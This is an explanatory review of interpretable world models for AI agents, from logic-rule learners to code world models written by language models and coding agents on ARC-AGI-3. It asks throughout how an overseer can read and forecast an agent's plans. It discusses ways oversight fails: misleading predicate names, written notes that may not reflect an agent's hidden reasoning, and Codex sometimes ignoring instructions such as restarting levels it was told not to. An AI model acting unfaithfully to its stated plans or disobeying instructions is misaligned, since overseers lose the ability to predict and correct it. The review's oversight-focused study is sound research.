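People have traditionally written such rules by hand. Inductive logic programming, a branch of AI, learns them from examples, and it sometimes needs concepts that nobody has supplied. Suppose a program knows everyone's mother and father and has to define "grandparent". It needs four rules, one for each combination of mother and father across two generations. If it first defines a new relation, inv(A, B), that is true when A is B's mother or father, it needs only one rule for "grandparent": A is C's grandparent if inv(A, B) and inv(B, C) are true for some B.

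Logicians call such relations *predicates*, and creating new ones is *predicate invention*. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) compares it to Galileo's invention of acceleration.

*Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, February 2026) presents an agent that revises a world model made of logical rules while it plays. At each step, the agent predicts what will change and compares the prediction with what happens. If it missed a change, it builds new rules to explain it, inventing predicates where necessary. If it predicted a change that didn't happen, it deletes the rules responsible.

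New rules have to fit one of a few templates, such as "P(X, Y) is true if Q(X, Y) and R(Y) are true". If Q(X, Y) means moving from X to Y and R(Y) means that square Y contains lava, then P(X, Y) means moving from X into lava at Y.

Crespo-Fernández and colleagues tested the agent on Lava Crossing, a small grid game. By its 23rd step, the agent had settled on 43 rules, of which 28 defined invented predicates, 13 added facts and 2 removed them. With a standard planner, it reached the goal in its second episode, while PPO first did so after almost 130 episodes. The same rules worked on a larger grid because they refer to relations between squares rather than particular squares. They acknowledge that a logic-based learner should be expected to do better on this kind of game.

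The agent builds rules only from changes it has seen, so it presumably had to walk into lava once to learn that lava kills. An overseer who read its model before then would have found no rule about lava, and a plan that crossed the lava would have looked like an ordinary walk.

Crespo-Fernández and colleagues prove that the agent will find the correct rules if its templates can express them. But their proof allows the agent to keep incorrect rules that nothing has contradicted yet. An overseer who reads all 43 rules can't tell from the text alone which ones are coincidences.

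### What to call p2

The agent names the predicates it invents p1, p2, p3 and so on, so the researchers had to work out that p2 means "moving" and p5 means "moving into lava". According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), older methods of predicate invention also often produced predicates with no clear meaning.

An invented predicate is still much easier to interpret than an unlabelled number in a latent state. Its definition is exact, and an overseer can trace it back, one definition at a time, to facts that people named. This is manageable with 28 definitions but would be slow with thousands, especially if each depended on several others.

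Naming the predicates makes the rules quicker to read, and *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) looks at using language models to choose the names. But a name can suggest a broader meaning than the predicate's definition. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues refer in one place to "moving into lava" and in another to "danger", apparently meaning the same concept. An overseer who saw a plan with no "danger" in it might think it was safe, although the predicate covers only lava and would not flag a monster.

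*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that a language model propose predicates and a logic program check them. The logic program can find contradictions and missing cases, but it can't check the predicates' names, because renaming p5 to "safe" would leave every prediction the same.

### Learning to recognise the concepts

Crespo-Fernández and colleagues' agent receives its surroundings as a list of facts, not as an image. By contrast, CGWM, the system Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues describe in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (October 2026), learned to recognise concepts in images. The researchers named the concepts and wrote all the rules by hand.

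Their harder environment, Two Rooms, is a 9-by-15 grid. The agent has to step on a button to open a door, then reach a goal in the other room without touching lava. For each training run, the system was told only whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. It had to infer the rest from the rules. For example, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, and the next square isn't the door, then that square must be a wall.

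The network could satisfy every rule about what happens to the agent by never detecting an agent. Andreoni and colleagues prevented this by stopping training from changing the "if" part of such rules. The system then recognised the concepts with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.25 without the fix, and its predictions 40 steps ahead also scored 1.00. Even when people name every concept and supply every rule, an output labelled "wall" may not detect walls, so an overseer would need to test the labels.

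To plan, CGWM looks at the first image, searches for a sequence of up to 40 moves, and carries it out without looking again:

| Test | CGWM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms without lava | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms with lava | 96.3% | – |
| Three times as much lava | 88.4% | – |
| Door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, a sliding puzzle | 100% | 69.1% |

LeWM also did far worse in the two tests without a figure here, although it could look again every five moves. For the test with the moving door, the researchers replaced only the written rules and did not retrain the network.

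These results are also encouraging for an overseer. Because CGWM never changes its plan, each success means that the moves an overseer could have read at the start led to the goal. The agent meets all four conditions, but largely because its designers simplified the problem. They supplied complete rules for a world with no randomness, in which a single image shows everything that matters. The images are also easier to interpret than a camera's view of a real room, because they are already divided into squares of eight by eight pixels, which the network classifies separately.

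Andreoni and colleagues say they deliberately chose this restricted setting as a first step. They suggest adding learned components for whatever the written rules don't cover, and learning missing rules from data. They also warn that with weaker knowledge, a network may learn "reasoning shortcuts", which satisfy the rules but give the concepts the wrong meanings.

By contrast, Crespo-Fernández and colleagues' agent learns the rules, but people have to define the basic facts and choose the templates. The researchers argue that the templates are general enough to reuse in other environments, and that the agent can often make up for a missing one by combining others. They hope to use neural networks to learn the basic facts as well. An agent that learned both the basic facts and the rules from images would need much less help from people, but if a prediction was wrong, it could be hard to tell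 whether the rule was false or the network had misread the image.

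## World models that language models write as programs

Crespo-Fernández and colleagues' agent can only learn rules that fit its templates. A programming language is much less restrictive, because a Python function, for example, can count, loop and do arithmetic. Language models also write Python well, so since 2024 several research groups have had them write an agent's world model as source code.

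The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates systems in which the language model is the world model, and is asked what will happen next, from systems in which it only writes the world model as code. In the second kind, the predictions come from running the code. An overseer can read that code, run it on any situation and change a line to see what difference it makes.

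### The first versions

WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) wrote Python models of simple grid worlds while acting in them. It kept a set of candidate programs and repeatedly picked one for the language model to repair, partly at random but favouring programs that had predicted well.

*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar method, GIF-MCTS, at about the same time. It learns from recordings, which for most of the paper's 18 environments consisted of five random runs and five better but imperfect ones. Its tree search looks for a good program rather than a good move. At each branch, the language model generates the rest of a program, improves one that predicted a step wrongly, or fixes one that crashed.

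To guide the search, each program gets an accuracy score:

A = (1/N) Σ (⅓·[next state correct] + ⅓·[reward correct] + ⅓·[ending correct]).

Each bracket is 1 if the program's prediction matches the recording and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of recorded steps. By this formula, a program that always predicted the reward and the ending correctly but never the next state would score 67%. An overseer would learn almost nothing from that program's forecasts, so it matters which predictions an accuracy figure includes.

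Dainese and colleagues found that running such a program was between ten thousand and a million times faster than asking a language model for each prediction. Planners need that speed because they may simulate thousands of steps before each real one. But the method assumed an environment with no randomness and no hidden information, which rules out most card games.

### From a rulebook to a move

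Google DeepMind removed both restrictions in October 2025. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, built an agent that learns two-player games, including games with dice and hidden cards:

1. The agent receives the rules in English and plays a few games at random. In the experiments, it had recordings of five games.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, writes a Python program with separate functions for the legal moves, the next state, what each player can see, the odds of chance events, the rewards and the end of the game.
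3. The system turns every recorded step into tests. It runs the program from the recorded state and checks whether the predictions match what happened. The share of tests that the program passes is its *transition accuracy*.
4. If a test fails, Gemini gets the error message and rewrites the program. The system keeps several versions and chooses which to repair in much the same way as WorldCoder. It stops when one version passes every test, or after 500 attempts.
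5. The program is then final. Before each move, MCTS runs 1,000 simulations in it.

Lehrach and colleagues then tested the programs on 10,000 steps from 100 other games, where each player either moved at random or used tree search with the real rules. They also had the agent play Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. The agent played 100 games (or, in some games, scored rounds) as first player and 100 as second:

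| Game | Accuracy on other games | Average requests to Gemini | Result against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 2.0 | nearly all draws |
| Connect Four | 100% | 2.0 | won every game |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe* | 100% | 2.4 | won 91% |
| Generalised chess* | 100% | 5.2 | won every game, 189 of 200 by forfeit |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 16.8 | won every game, all by forfeit |
| Quadranto* | 100% | 6.0 | won 83% |
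| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 4.4 | ahead on average, with wide variation |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 23.0 | scored higher |
| Hand of War* | 98.1% | 144.0 | won 34%, lost 59% |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 500.0 | won, almost always by forfeit |

The researchers invented the four games marked with an asterisk, so Gemini can't have seen their code in training. The last five games involve hidden information. (For gin rummy, the paper's text gives a slightly higher accuracy of 79%.)

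The agent matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games, but several of those wins are weak evidence of its skill because players forfeited if they tried an illegal move, and the arena did not list the legal moves. The clearest evidence comes from Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe, where Gemini rarely or never forfeited but still lost.

Gin rummy has a complicated scoring phase, and no version of the program came close to passing every test. The agent forfeited 94% of its games against a planner that had the real rules. An overseer who used this program to forecast play would often have predicted moves that the real game doesn't allow.

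### A program that passes every test

A program can also pass every recorded test and still give a wrong forecast. Suppose a language model writes this function for a version of the robot's room with several boxes:

```python
def step(robot, boxes, move, walls):
    ahead = (robot[0] + move[0], robot[1] + move[1])
    if ahead in walls:
        return robot, boxes
    if ahead in boxes:
        beyond = (ahead[0] + move[0], ahead[1] + move[1])
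        if beyond in walls:
            return robot, boxes
        boxes = (boxes - {ahead}) | {beyond}
    return ahead, boxes
```

Each square is a pair of row and column numbers, and `boxes` is the set of squares that contain a box. The function keeps the robot in place if a wall is ahead. If a box is ahead, the function moves the box one square further, unless a wall is in the way.

The recordings contain 200 moves:

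| What the robot did | Recorded moves | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Walked onto free floor | 130 | 130 |
| Walked into a wall | 45 | 45 |
| Pushed a box onto free floor | 18 | 18 |
| Pushed a box against a wall | 7 | 7 |

The transition accuracy is 100%, but the robot never pushed one box against another. In the real game, the second box blocks the push. The function checks only for walls, so it moves the first box onto the second one's square. A Python set can't contain the same square twice, so the two boxes become one.

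Now the agent uses this function to plan in a new room:

```
# # # # #
# . T . #
# R B C #
# . . . #
# # # # #
```

Box C is already on its target, and box B still has to reach target T. In the real game, the shortest solution is down, right, up, which pushes B onto T. If each move subtracts 1 point and solving the level adds 10, this plan scores 7. But in the program, a single move right pushes B into C and makes B vanish. Every remaining box is then on a target, so the program counts the level as solved and the plan scores 9.

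A thorough planner will therefore choose "right", but when the real robot pushes, nothing moves. If the program is no longer revised, as in Lehrach and colleagues' system, the robot may keep pushing forever. An overseer who read the plan would have predicted the robot's first action but been wrong about its outcome.

More data would help only partly. If a random player pushes one box against another on 0.5% of moves, the chance that 200 moves include no such push is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. A test of 10,000 moves would almost certainly include such pushes, but a program that got them all wrong would still score about 99.5%. The planner picks out the one kind of move that the program gets wrong, as with the robot whose model let it drag the box backwards.

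Something similar may have happened in backgammon. Lehrach and colleagues describe their agent as about as good as the same planner with the real rules in every fully visible game, but in their detailed results it won only 15 of 200 backgammon games against that planner. They don't explain the gap, but rare errors may add up. The planner estimates the value of each new position by playing ten random games from it, so 1,000 simulations involve about 10,000 imagined games. If each lasted 100 steps, an error rate of 0.07% would mean roughly 700 wrong predictions for every real move. The programs also scored 100% on steps from games against Gemini, but Gemini forfeited all of those games, so the steps may have covered little of backgammon.

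As with SINDy-RL's equations, a person can find the mistake by reading the code. Someone who knows Sokoban might notice that the line `if beyond in walls` should also check for boxes, and could fix it in a few seconds. But someone unfamiliar with the environment might not know that a second box should block the push.

Testers can also check a program without relying on recordings. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, run 100 random games inside each program and check properties that any game should have. For example, repeating an action in the same state should give the same result, and an unfinished game should always have a legal move. The box-pushing function would pass both checks. The researchers also ask a strong language model to read the rules and write roughly five test scenarios per game,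 including boundary cases such as illegal moves. These could catch the vanishing box if one of them included pushing two boxes in a row.

### What the rules leave out

Even a program with no errors describes only what can happen. Someone who knows the rules of chess can list White's 20 possible first moves, but can't tell from the rules which one a particular player will choose. An overseer would likewise need several things besides the rules to forecast the next move of Lehrach and colleagues' agent.

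Gemini can also write a value function, which estimates how good a position is. The system has no record of correct values to test it against, so Gemini writes several and the system runs a tournament between agents that use them. The agent ended up using a value function in only two of the ten games, generalised tic-tac-toe and Bargaining, and relied on random playouts in the other eight. A value function is also readable code, but an overseer would have to apply it to hundreds of positions to see which move it favours.

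The planner's choice of move can depend on its search budget, even when the rules stay the same. With 50 simulations, it might choose a push that traps a box several moves later, but with 1,000 it might find the problem and choose a different move.

The **random seed** is the number that determines the computer's random choices. Suppose two moves lead to wins in 50.5% and 50% of random playouts, and the planner tries each 5,000 times. Each estimate will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points, so the worse move will look better about 31% of the time. When two moves are exactly equal, like the two routes in the robot's room, the seed may determine whether the robot crosses the red square.

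In a card game, the agent can't see its opponent's hand, but MCTS has to start from a complete position. Gemini therefore writes another function that generates a history of the game consistent with what the agent has seen. The planner samples many of these histories and searches from each one.

To test this function, the system replays each invented history in the program and checks that it reproduces what the agent saw. Passing shows that the guess is possible, but not that it is likely. Lehrach and colleagues illustrate their planner with a simplified poker game that uses only a jack, a queen and a king. If the agent holds the king, its opponent is equally likely to have the queen or the jack. A function that always guessed the jack would pass these tests as long as the opponent's card stayed hidden, but the agent would then plan as if the opponent never had the queen. To forecast the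 agent's bet, an overseer who could see both cards would need to use the agent's guesses about the opponent's card instead of the card itself.

These functions passed between 94% and 100% of the tests in four of the five hidden-information games, and 54% in gin rummy. In a harder version, the recordings never revealed the hidden information. The pass rate in Bargaining then fell to 67%, so about a third of the guesses contradicted something the agent had seen. The agent still scored at least as well as Gemini. So, as with TD-MPC2, good results don't show that the agent has an accurate picture of the state.

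An overseer who has all of this can run the same search and get the same move. Without the seed, they can run the search many times and estimate how likely each move is. Either way they are simulating the agent, as Chung and colleagues did with DRC, and this takes fairly little compute because the code is fast. But in a two-player game the forecast is reliable for only one move, because the agent will search again after its opponent replies.

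Lehrach and colleagues also trained neural-network policies inside the programs, so that the agent could act without searching. Like SINDy-RL, this approach combines readable dynamics with an unreadable policy. In Connect Four, the policy lost every game to the agent that searched.

### Many small rules

A complicated environment is hard to model in a single program. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) uses hundreds of short programs, each covering one regularity. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must fetch a key while avoiding a skull, one program might state that touching the skull kills the player. Another might give the player's speed when walking left on a platform.

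A language model writes these rules from a recording of less than 1,000 frames. The system then gives each rule a weight according to how well it helps to explain the recording, and deletes rules with very low weights. If rule i gives the outcome o a probability of p_i(o) and has a weight of θ_i, the combined prediction is

p(o) ∝ p₁(o)^θ₁ × p₂(o)^θ₂ × p₃(o)^θ₃ × …

The symbol ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

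PoE-World's finished model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder's had fewer than 100, and it predicted that the player could fly around the map and fire bullets, which don't exist in the game. PoE-World was the only method in the comparison that got the key, which PPO failed to get even after 20 million steps. In Pong, PoE-World did better than the other methods trained on little data, but it still lost by an average of 12 points, while PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps.

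It predicted the whole next scene correctly for only 31% of random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, though this was better than WorldCoder's 10%. It also learned from a list of objects supplied by separate software, not from pixels, and the researchers had to adapt that software by hand for each game.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, which uses the same formula, but each of its rules has a condition and predicts only the things it concerns. A rule about mining stone, for example, applies only if the player is facing stone and has a pickaxe. OneLife learns from a single playthrough of the survival game Crafter, without being told any goals or rewards.

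Khan and colleagues print several of the rules, including two about skeletons. Under one rule, a skeleton is equally likely to stay in its column or move to the column on either side. Under the other, it stays where it is. Each rule is easy to read, but both apply all the time and they contradict each other, so the model's predictions depend on their weights.

Suppose the second rule gives a 90% chance to the skeleton's present column and 5% to each neighbour. The first rule treats all three columns equally, so its weight makes no difference here. But the weight of the second rule matters a lot:

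| Weight of the "stays still" rule | Combined chance that the skeleton stays in its column |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 51% |

An overseer who read only the two rules couldn't tell whether the skeleton was likely to move. They could calculate the prediction by hand for two rules, but with hundreds they would have to run the model to find out what it predicts, then read the rules to find out why.

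Another problem is that both systems predict each property of each object independently, so they can assign probability to impossible outcomes even when every rule is correct. Suppose a robot's push has an even chance of succeeding, and the robot and the box either both move or both stay still. A model that predicts the two positions independently gives a 25% chance that the robot moves and the box doesn't, which would put them on the same square.

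PoE-World deals with this by adding hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the constraints raised the number of successful planning attempts from two in nine to five in nine, while next-scene accuracy rose only from 30% to 31%. Nine attempts is a small sample, but the result again suggests that average accuracy may not measure what matters most for a plan.

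Khan and colleagues tested OneLife by mixing the true next state with six to ten altered versions that broke the game's rules. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% when they used PoE-World's method of setting the weights and 8.5% for random guessing. It did better than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios.

OneLife did better at a coarser task. Khan and colleagues wrote two plans for each of three goals, averaging about 18 steps, and ran them in the model. The better plan got the higher predicted reward every time. For example, they compared crafting a sword before fighting zombies with fighting them immediately. The real rewards were 2.0 and 1.0, and the model predicted 2.03 and 1.67, greatly underestimating the difference. This is encouraging for an overseer who already has an agent's plan and wants to know roughly how it will turn out, but the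 test didn't involve predicting which plan an agent would choose.

### Checking predictions several frames ahead

Most of these accuracy figures are for a single step, but a plan depends on many steps in a row. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) tested world models over longer stretches. Its system returns to a single program, whose rules run in a fixed order instead of voting with weights. The language model that writes the program also gets a short file describing the game's objects, controls and layout.

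To check a prediction, they start the program and the real game from the same situation and hold down one button in both, for 16 frames in Skiing and eight in the other three games. The prediction counts as correct only if the player ends up at exactly the same pixel position in both.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio passed this test for 48.7% of the actions the agent chose, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. Both models used Mind-Studio's planner because PoE-World's own was too slow. Mind-Studio scored 95% in Assault, a shooting game, but only 9% in Skiing. Dong and colleagues point out that small errors build up. If a program moves the player three pixels per frame instead of two, the error grows from one pixel after the first frame to eight after the eighth, which could determine whether the player stands on a platform or falls off it.

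The results for individual buttons are more useful to an overseer than the average. In Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio was right 99% of the time when the player did nothing and about half the time when the player walked left or right. It was right 1% of the time or less for up, down and fire (which makes the player jump). An overseer could put some trust in a forecast of the player walking along a platform, but none in a forecast that involved a jump or a ladder.

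The test holds one button down, so it doesn't check plans that combine different actions. It also scores only the player's position, which Dong and colleagues chose because it depends most directly on the action. But an overseer may care more about what happens to everything else, such as a vase.

More accurate predictions didn't always lead to better play. In 56 comparisons between world models with different accuracies, the agent with the more accurate model did better in 16, tied in 28, and did worse in 12. In one run of Assault, an agent that could look ahead in the real game scored 0, while agents with the two program models scored 42 and 63.

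One reason is that another language model chooses the moves. It sees a table of what the program predicts for each button and chooses a button, but the program doesn't determine its choice. When Dong and colleagues gave the same Montezuma program to five different language models, the agents completed between two and eight of the eight subgoals. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the variation may be chance. But an overseer still couldn't have told from the program which of the five agents they were dealing with.

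### Plans made of named steps

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents TheoryCoder, which comes closest to making the choice of moves readable as well as the rules. Its model has two levels. The top level consists of named steps with conditions and results, which people write by hand, like the logical rules in the robot's room. The lower level is a Python program that predicts the effect of each move. The language model GPT-4o writes and revises this program.

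In the version of Sokoban they used, the player pushes boxes into holes. The only named step is `push_to_hole`. It requires a box that isn't in a hole yet, and its result is that the box is in a hole and no other box is stuck. To solve a level, TheoryCoder plans twice:

1. One planner puts the named steps in order, such as "push box 1 into a hole, then push box 2 into a hole".
2. For each step, a second planner tries every sequence of one move in the Python program, then every sequence of two moves, and so on, until it finds one that produces the step's result.

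The agent then carries out the moves. An overseer can read the first plan as a summary and the second as a detailed forecast. The second planner makes no random choices and doesn't estimate values, so anyone with the same files can reproduce its plan.

TheoryCoder solved all five Sokoban levels with a single request to GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model that had to write out the moves itself, solved one level with 25 requests. Across four games, TheoryCoder needed 11 requests and o1 needed 132. The named steps also made planning much faster, because the second planner could handle one box at a time. On one level, they cut planning time from 150 seconds to 0.4 seconds.

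These were grid games with no randomness, and people had to choose the named steps. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them is tedious and that people may disagree about which steps are right.

A name can also hide a side effect. Ahmed and colleagues had to include "no other box is stuck" in the result of `push_to_hole`, because otherwise the agent could push one box into a hole while trapping another in a corner, and the summary would look the same whether or not the second box was trapped. Similarly, if the robot in the small room had a step called `push_to_target`, its summary would be identical for the upper and lower routes, and the overseer would have to read the individual moves to see whether the robot was going to cross the red square.

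As with the logical rules, the overseer could rule out the upper route by adding "vase intact" to the step's result, if the program tracks the vase. But adding "robot not on the red square" wouldn't work, because the planner checks the result only at the end of the step, and by then the robot has crossed the square.

When a plan fails, TheoryCoder compares the program's predictions with what happened and prompts GPT-4o to correct the code. In one level of the puzzle game Baba Is You, the agent had to clear a path by pushing rocks into goop, which destroys both. GPT-4o needed four attempts to code this rule correctly. The first version removed the rock but left the goop, and the third made an irrelevant change to a flag.

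If TheoryCoder can't find the error this way, it carries out exploratory plans to see what happens when it takes named steps whose conditions are met. The overseer can still read what the agent is about to try, but the agent is experimenting because its program may be wrong, so the predicted outcome is least reliable at these times.

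## Coding agents and their written models in ARC-AGI-3

TheoryCoder always chooses its moves with planners that use its written model. A general-purpose coding agent can write an equally good model and then choose its moves some other way. The agents in Rodionov's July 2026 study were free to do this when they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover by playing.

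### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player what the available actions do, which object they control or how to win. A game has several levels, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games (183 levels in total), 55 games for official tests and 55 for competitions.

Players score well by finishing levels in few actions. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, the score for a completed level is

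(human actions / agent actions)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. If the human benchmark is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only actions in the game affect the score, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that internal computation costs nothing. An agent therefore gains by testing a plan in its own world model first.

Scores depend heavily on what an agent can remember between actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the official test games when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. At the same effort level, it scored 98.6% when the set-up also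 preserved its hidden reasoning. Its best score was 99.9%.

Some of Astra's notes contain plans. One reads `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms in the game. Someone who had learned the shorthand could read this plan before Astra carried it out. But Astra played much better with its hidden reasoning, so the notes probably leave out a lot that it can use. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the better set-up also compresses long conversations.)

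### Four versions of one agent

Rodionov compared four versions of an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

- The prose version describes the game's rules in a text file.
- The program version also has to maintain a runnable world model and planning code, organised however it likes.
- The simplified-program version gets extra prompts between levels, asking it to replace special cases with general rules.
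- The checked-program version gets those prompts too, along with a fixed file structure and tools that replay its recorded moves through the program. The program has to redraw the 64-by-64 grid exactly after every move.

All four could run Python, so even the prose version could write short scripts and throw them away. Each version played each public game once with each of two language models, at two levels of reasoning effort. The average scores, in per cent, were:

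| Language model and effort | Prose | Program | Simplified program | Checked program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program raised the score by four points in one setting and lowered it in the other three, by almost eight points in the worst case. Rodionov suggests that with GPT-5.5, maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. The simplification prompts then raised the score by three to eight points in every setting except the weakest, where they lowered it by three.

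The checked program came first every time, but its lead over the simplified program ranged from 0.6 to 8.6 points. By Rodionov's measure, it also used about two to three times as much computing as prose. Because the checked program came with templates and a fixed structure as well as the replay tools, we can't tell from the study how much the checking itself contributed.

The language model and effort level often mattered more than the type of world model. The average score across the four versions rose from 34% in the weakest setting to 73% in the strongest.

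Some of the small differences may be luck. In one game at extra-high effort, the checked-program version scored 100% with GPT-5.4 but 4.8% with GPT-5.5, apparently because the GPT-5.5 agent got stuck on a wrong idea. A swing that large in one game moves a 25-game average by 3.8 points, which is more than the 2.3 points separating the checked-program and prose versions with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort.

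Rodionov then tested the prose and checked-program versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, after some updates to the system:

| Version and effort | Score | Levels unsolved | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, extra high | 92.3% | 5 | – |
| Checked program, extra high | 99.0% | 0 | 8,347 |
| Prose, maximum | 96.0% | 0 | 10,111 |
| Checked program, maximum | 98.8% | 0 | 7,758 |

At maximum effort and required to maintain only a prose model, the agent finished all 183 levels in 41% fewer actions than the human total of 17,135. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, so some of them may have been in its training data. Rodionov hid the games' names to make them harder to recognise, but warns that the results may not carry over to unseen games.

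### Prose or code for an overseer

Rodionov prompts every version to state clearly in its prose file what the model predicts, why the agent believes it, what objective the agent is pursuing and what it still can't explain. An overseer would want all of this, but a program that only predicts the next state needn't contain most of it.

A prose description can be vague. For example, "The robot pushes a box one square if there is room" leaves unclear whether a second box counts as an obstacle. A program either treats the second box as an obstacle or doesn't, and an overseer can run it to find out which, though the program may still be wrong about the game.

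Rodionov's results give developers little reason to use the checked program if they only want the agent to finish its task. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the checked-program version scored 2.8 points higher than the prose version but used 3.4 times as much computing. Developers who want a model that an overseer can run may have to require one specifically for oversight.

### Does the file decide the move?

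Rodionov measured how well the agents played but not whether their written models decided their moves. The prompts instructed the checked-program version to use its planner to guide its actions, but nothing in the system enforced this. Codex also didn't always follow instructions. It sometimes continued to the next level when it should have stopped, and occasionally restarted a level despite being told not to.

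Suppose the robot in the small room keeps a file with a correct description of the room's rules. The file could play any of these roles:

- It is a tool if the robot runs a search on the rules in the file and makes the move that the search recommends.
- It is a record if the robot works out the rules and its route in its own reasoning, then writes the rules down and never consults them. The file still matches the beliefs behind the robot's moves.
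- It is a by-product if the robot writes the file only because its instructions require one. It fits the rules to past moves, but chooses new moves in some other way, such as by remembering a similar game.

The text could be identical whether it is a tool, a record or a by-product. An overseer can use it to predict the robot's actions if it is a tool, or if it is a record that the robot keeps up to date. If it is a by-product, it may describe the room correctly but be wrong about what the robot expects to happen.

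To find out whether the file is a tool, someone could edit it and see whether the robot's behaviour follows. They could add a wall on the red square, for example. A robot that plans with the file will then always take the lower route. Since the robot might have taken that route anyway, the test would need many runs with the edit and many without it. (Bush and colleagues did something similar to a Sokoban network by editing its activations.)

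If the edit changes nothing, the file could still be either a record or a by-product. Mistakes shared by the file and the robot would help tell which. If the file wrongly allows the robot to drag boxes backwards, and the robot tries to drag one that way, the file probably reflects what the robot believes.

The test would be harder to run with a real coding agent, because the agent can look at the game, see that there is no wall and correct the file. This sensible correction wouldn't show that the agent normally ignores the file. So the edit should change something the agent can't check by looking, such as what happens when two boxes touch.

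The agent may also remember the original rule, because Codex normally keeps one conversation going for the whole game. When Codex crashed, Rodionov's system started a new conversation and asked Codex to reconstruct the situation from its files and the game client. To avoid the memory problem, a researcher could edit the world model just before such a restart, although the agent might detect the edit from the saved observations. If the agent's behaviour changed, this would show that the file can guide an agent that has lost its memory, but not that the file guides the agent in ordinary play.

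*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a related question, that watching an agent more closely is no substitute for intervening. When an agent does badly, its world model may have misled it, or its planner may have been too weak to find the best plan even with a perfect model. In some environments, both explanations fit the agent's behaviour exactly, however long someone watches. Even an observer who knows the planner and the world model may do no better than chance at choosing between the explanations, because they differ only in what would have happened after actions the agent never tried.

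### The closest experiments

Nobody seems to have published an edit test on a coding agent's written world model. The nearest equivalent is in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, where Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of four agent systems. That experience consisted of full records of earlier attempts and short lessons that a language model had drawn from them.

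Performance usually fell sharply when the researchers emptied the full records or replaced them with irrelevant ones. Altering the short lessons usually made little difference. For ReasoningBank, a system that had only short lessons, removing them lowered the success rate on all four web tasks, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols had almost no effect. The agent apparently benefited from having some text in that position, regardless of its meaning.

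A prose world model resembles those lessons because the agent condenses its experience into a few general statements. But Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the lessons being vague, so a file of exact game rules should be more useful. They also mostly measured whether agents succeeded, so they could have missed cases where an agent chose different actions and did just as well.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested more precise edits, though not on agents. In one of its four tasks, a language model receives a short Python function, writes out each variable's value step by step, and then gives the function's output. The researchers changed one value in the written steps and asked for the output again. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave outputs that matched its own steps 74% of the time, but after the edit, its outputs matched the edited steps only 17%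 of the time.

The model could still see the function, so it may have worked out the answer again without using the steps. When an outside program computed the answer from the written steps, most of the problem disappeared. A strong coding agent could likewise work out its next move from the game and ignore its written world model. To make sure the agent's moves depend on that model, developers could have a fixed planner choose every move from it, as TheoryCoder's designers did. The agent then couldn't act on anything it knew but hadn't written down.

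### Forecasts that rarely change an action

In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a prediction changes what an agent does. In their system, WorldEvolver, the agent first drafts an action. A language model serving as the world model then predicts the result, using a memory of earlier steps. If the model is confident enough, the agent sees the prediction and chooses again.

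The experiments used two types of agent, both running on the language model Gemma-4-26B-A4B, in text-based simulations of household chores and science experiments. The agents saw a forecast on about 58,000 steps and changed their draft on 10% of those steps. The rate ranged from 5.3% for one agent in the household tasks to 16.7% for the other in the science tasks.

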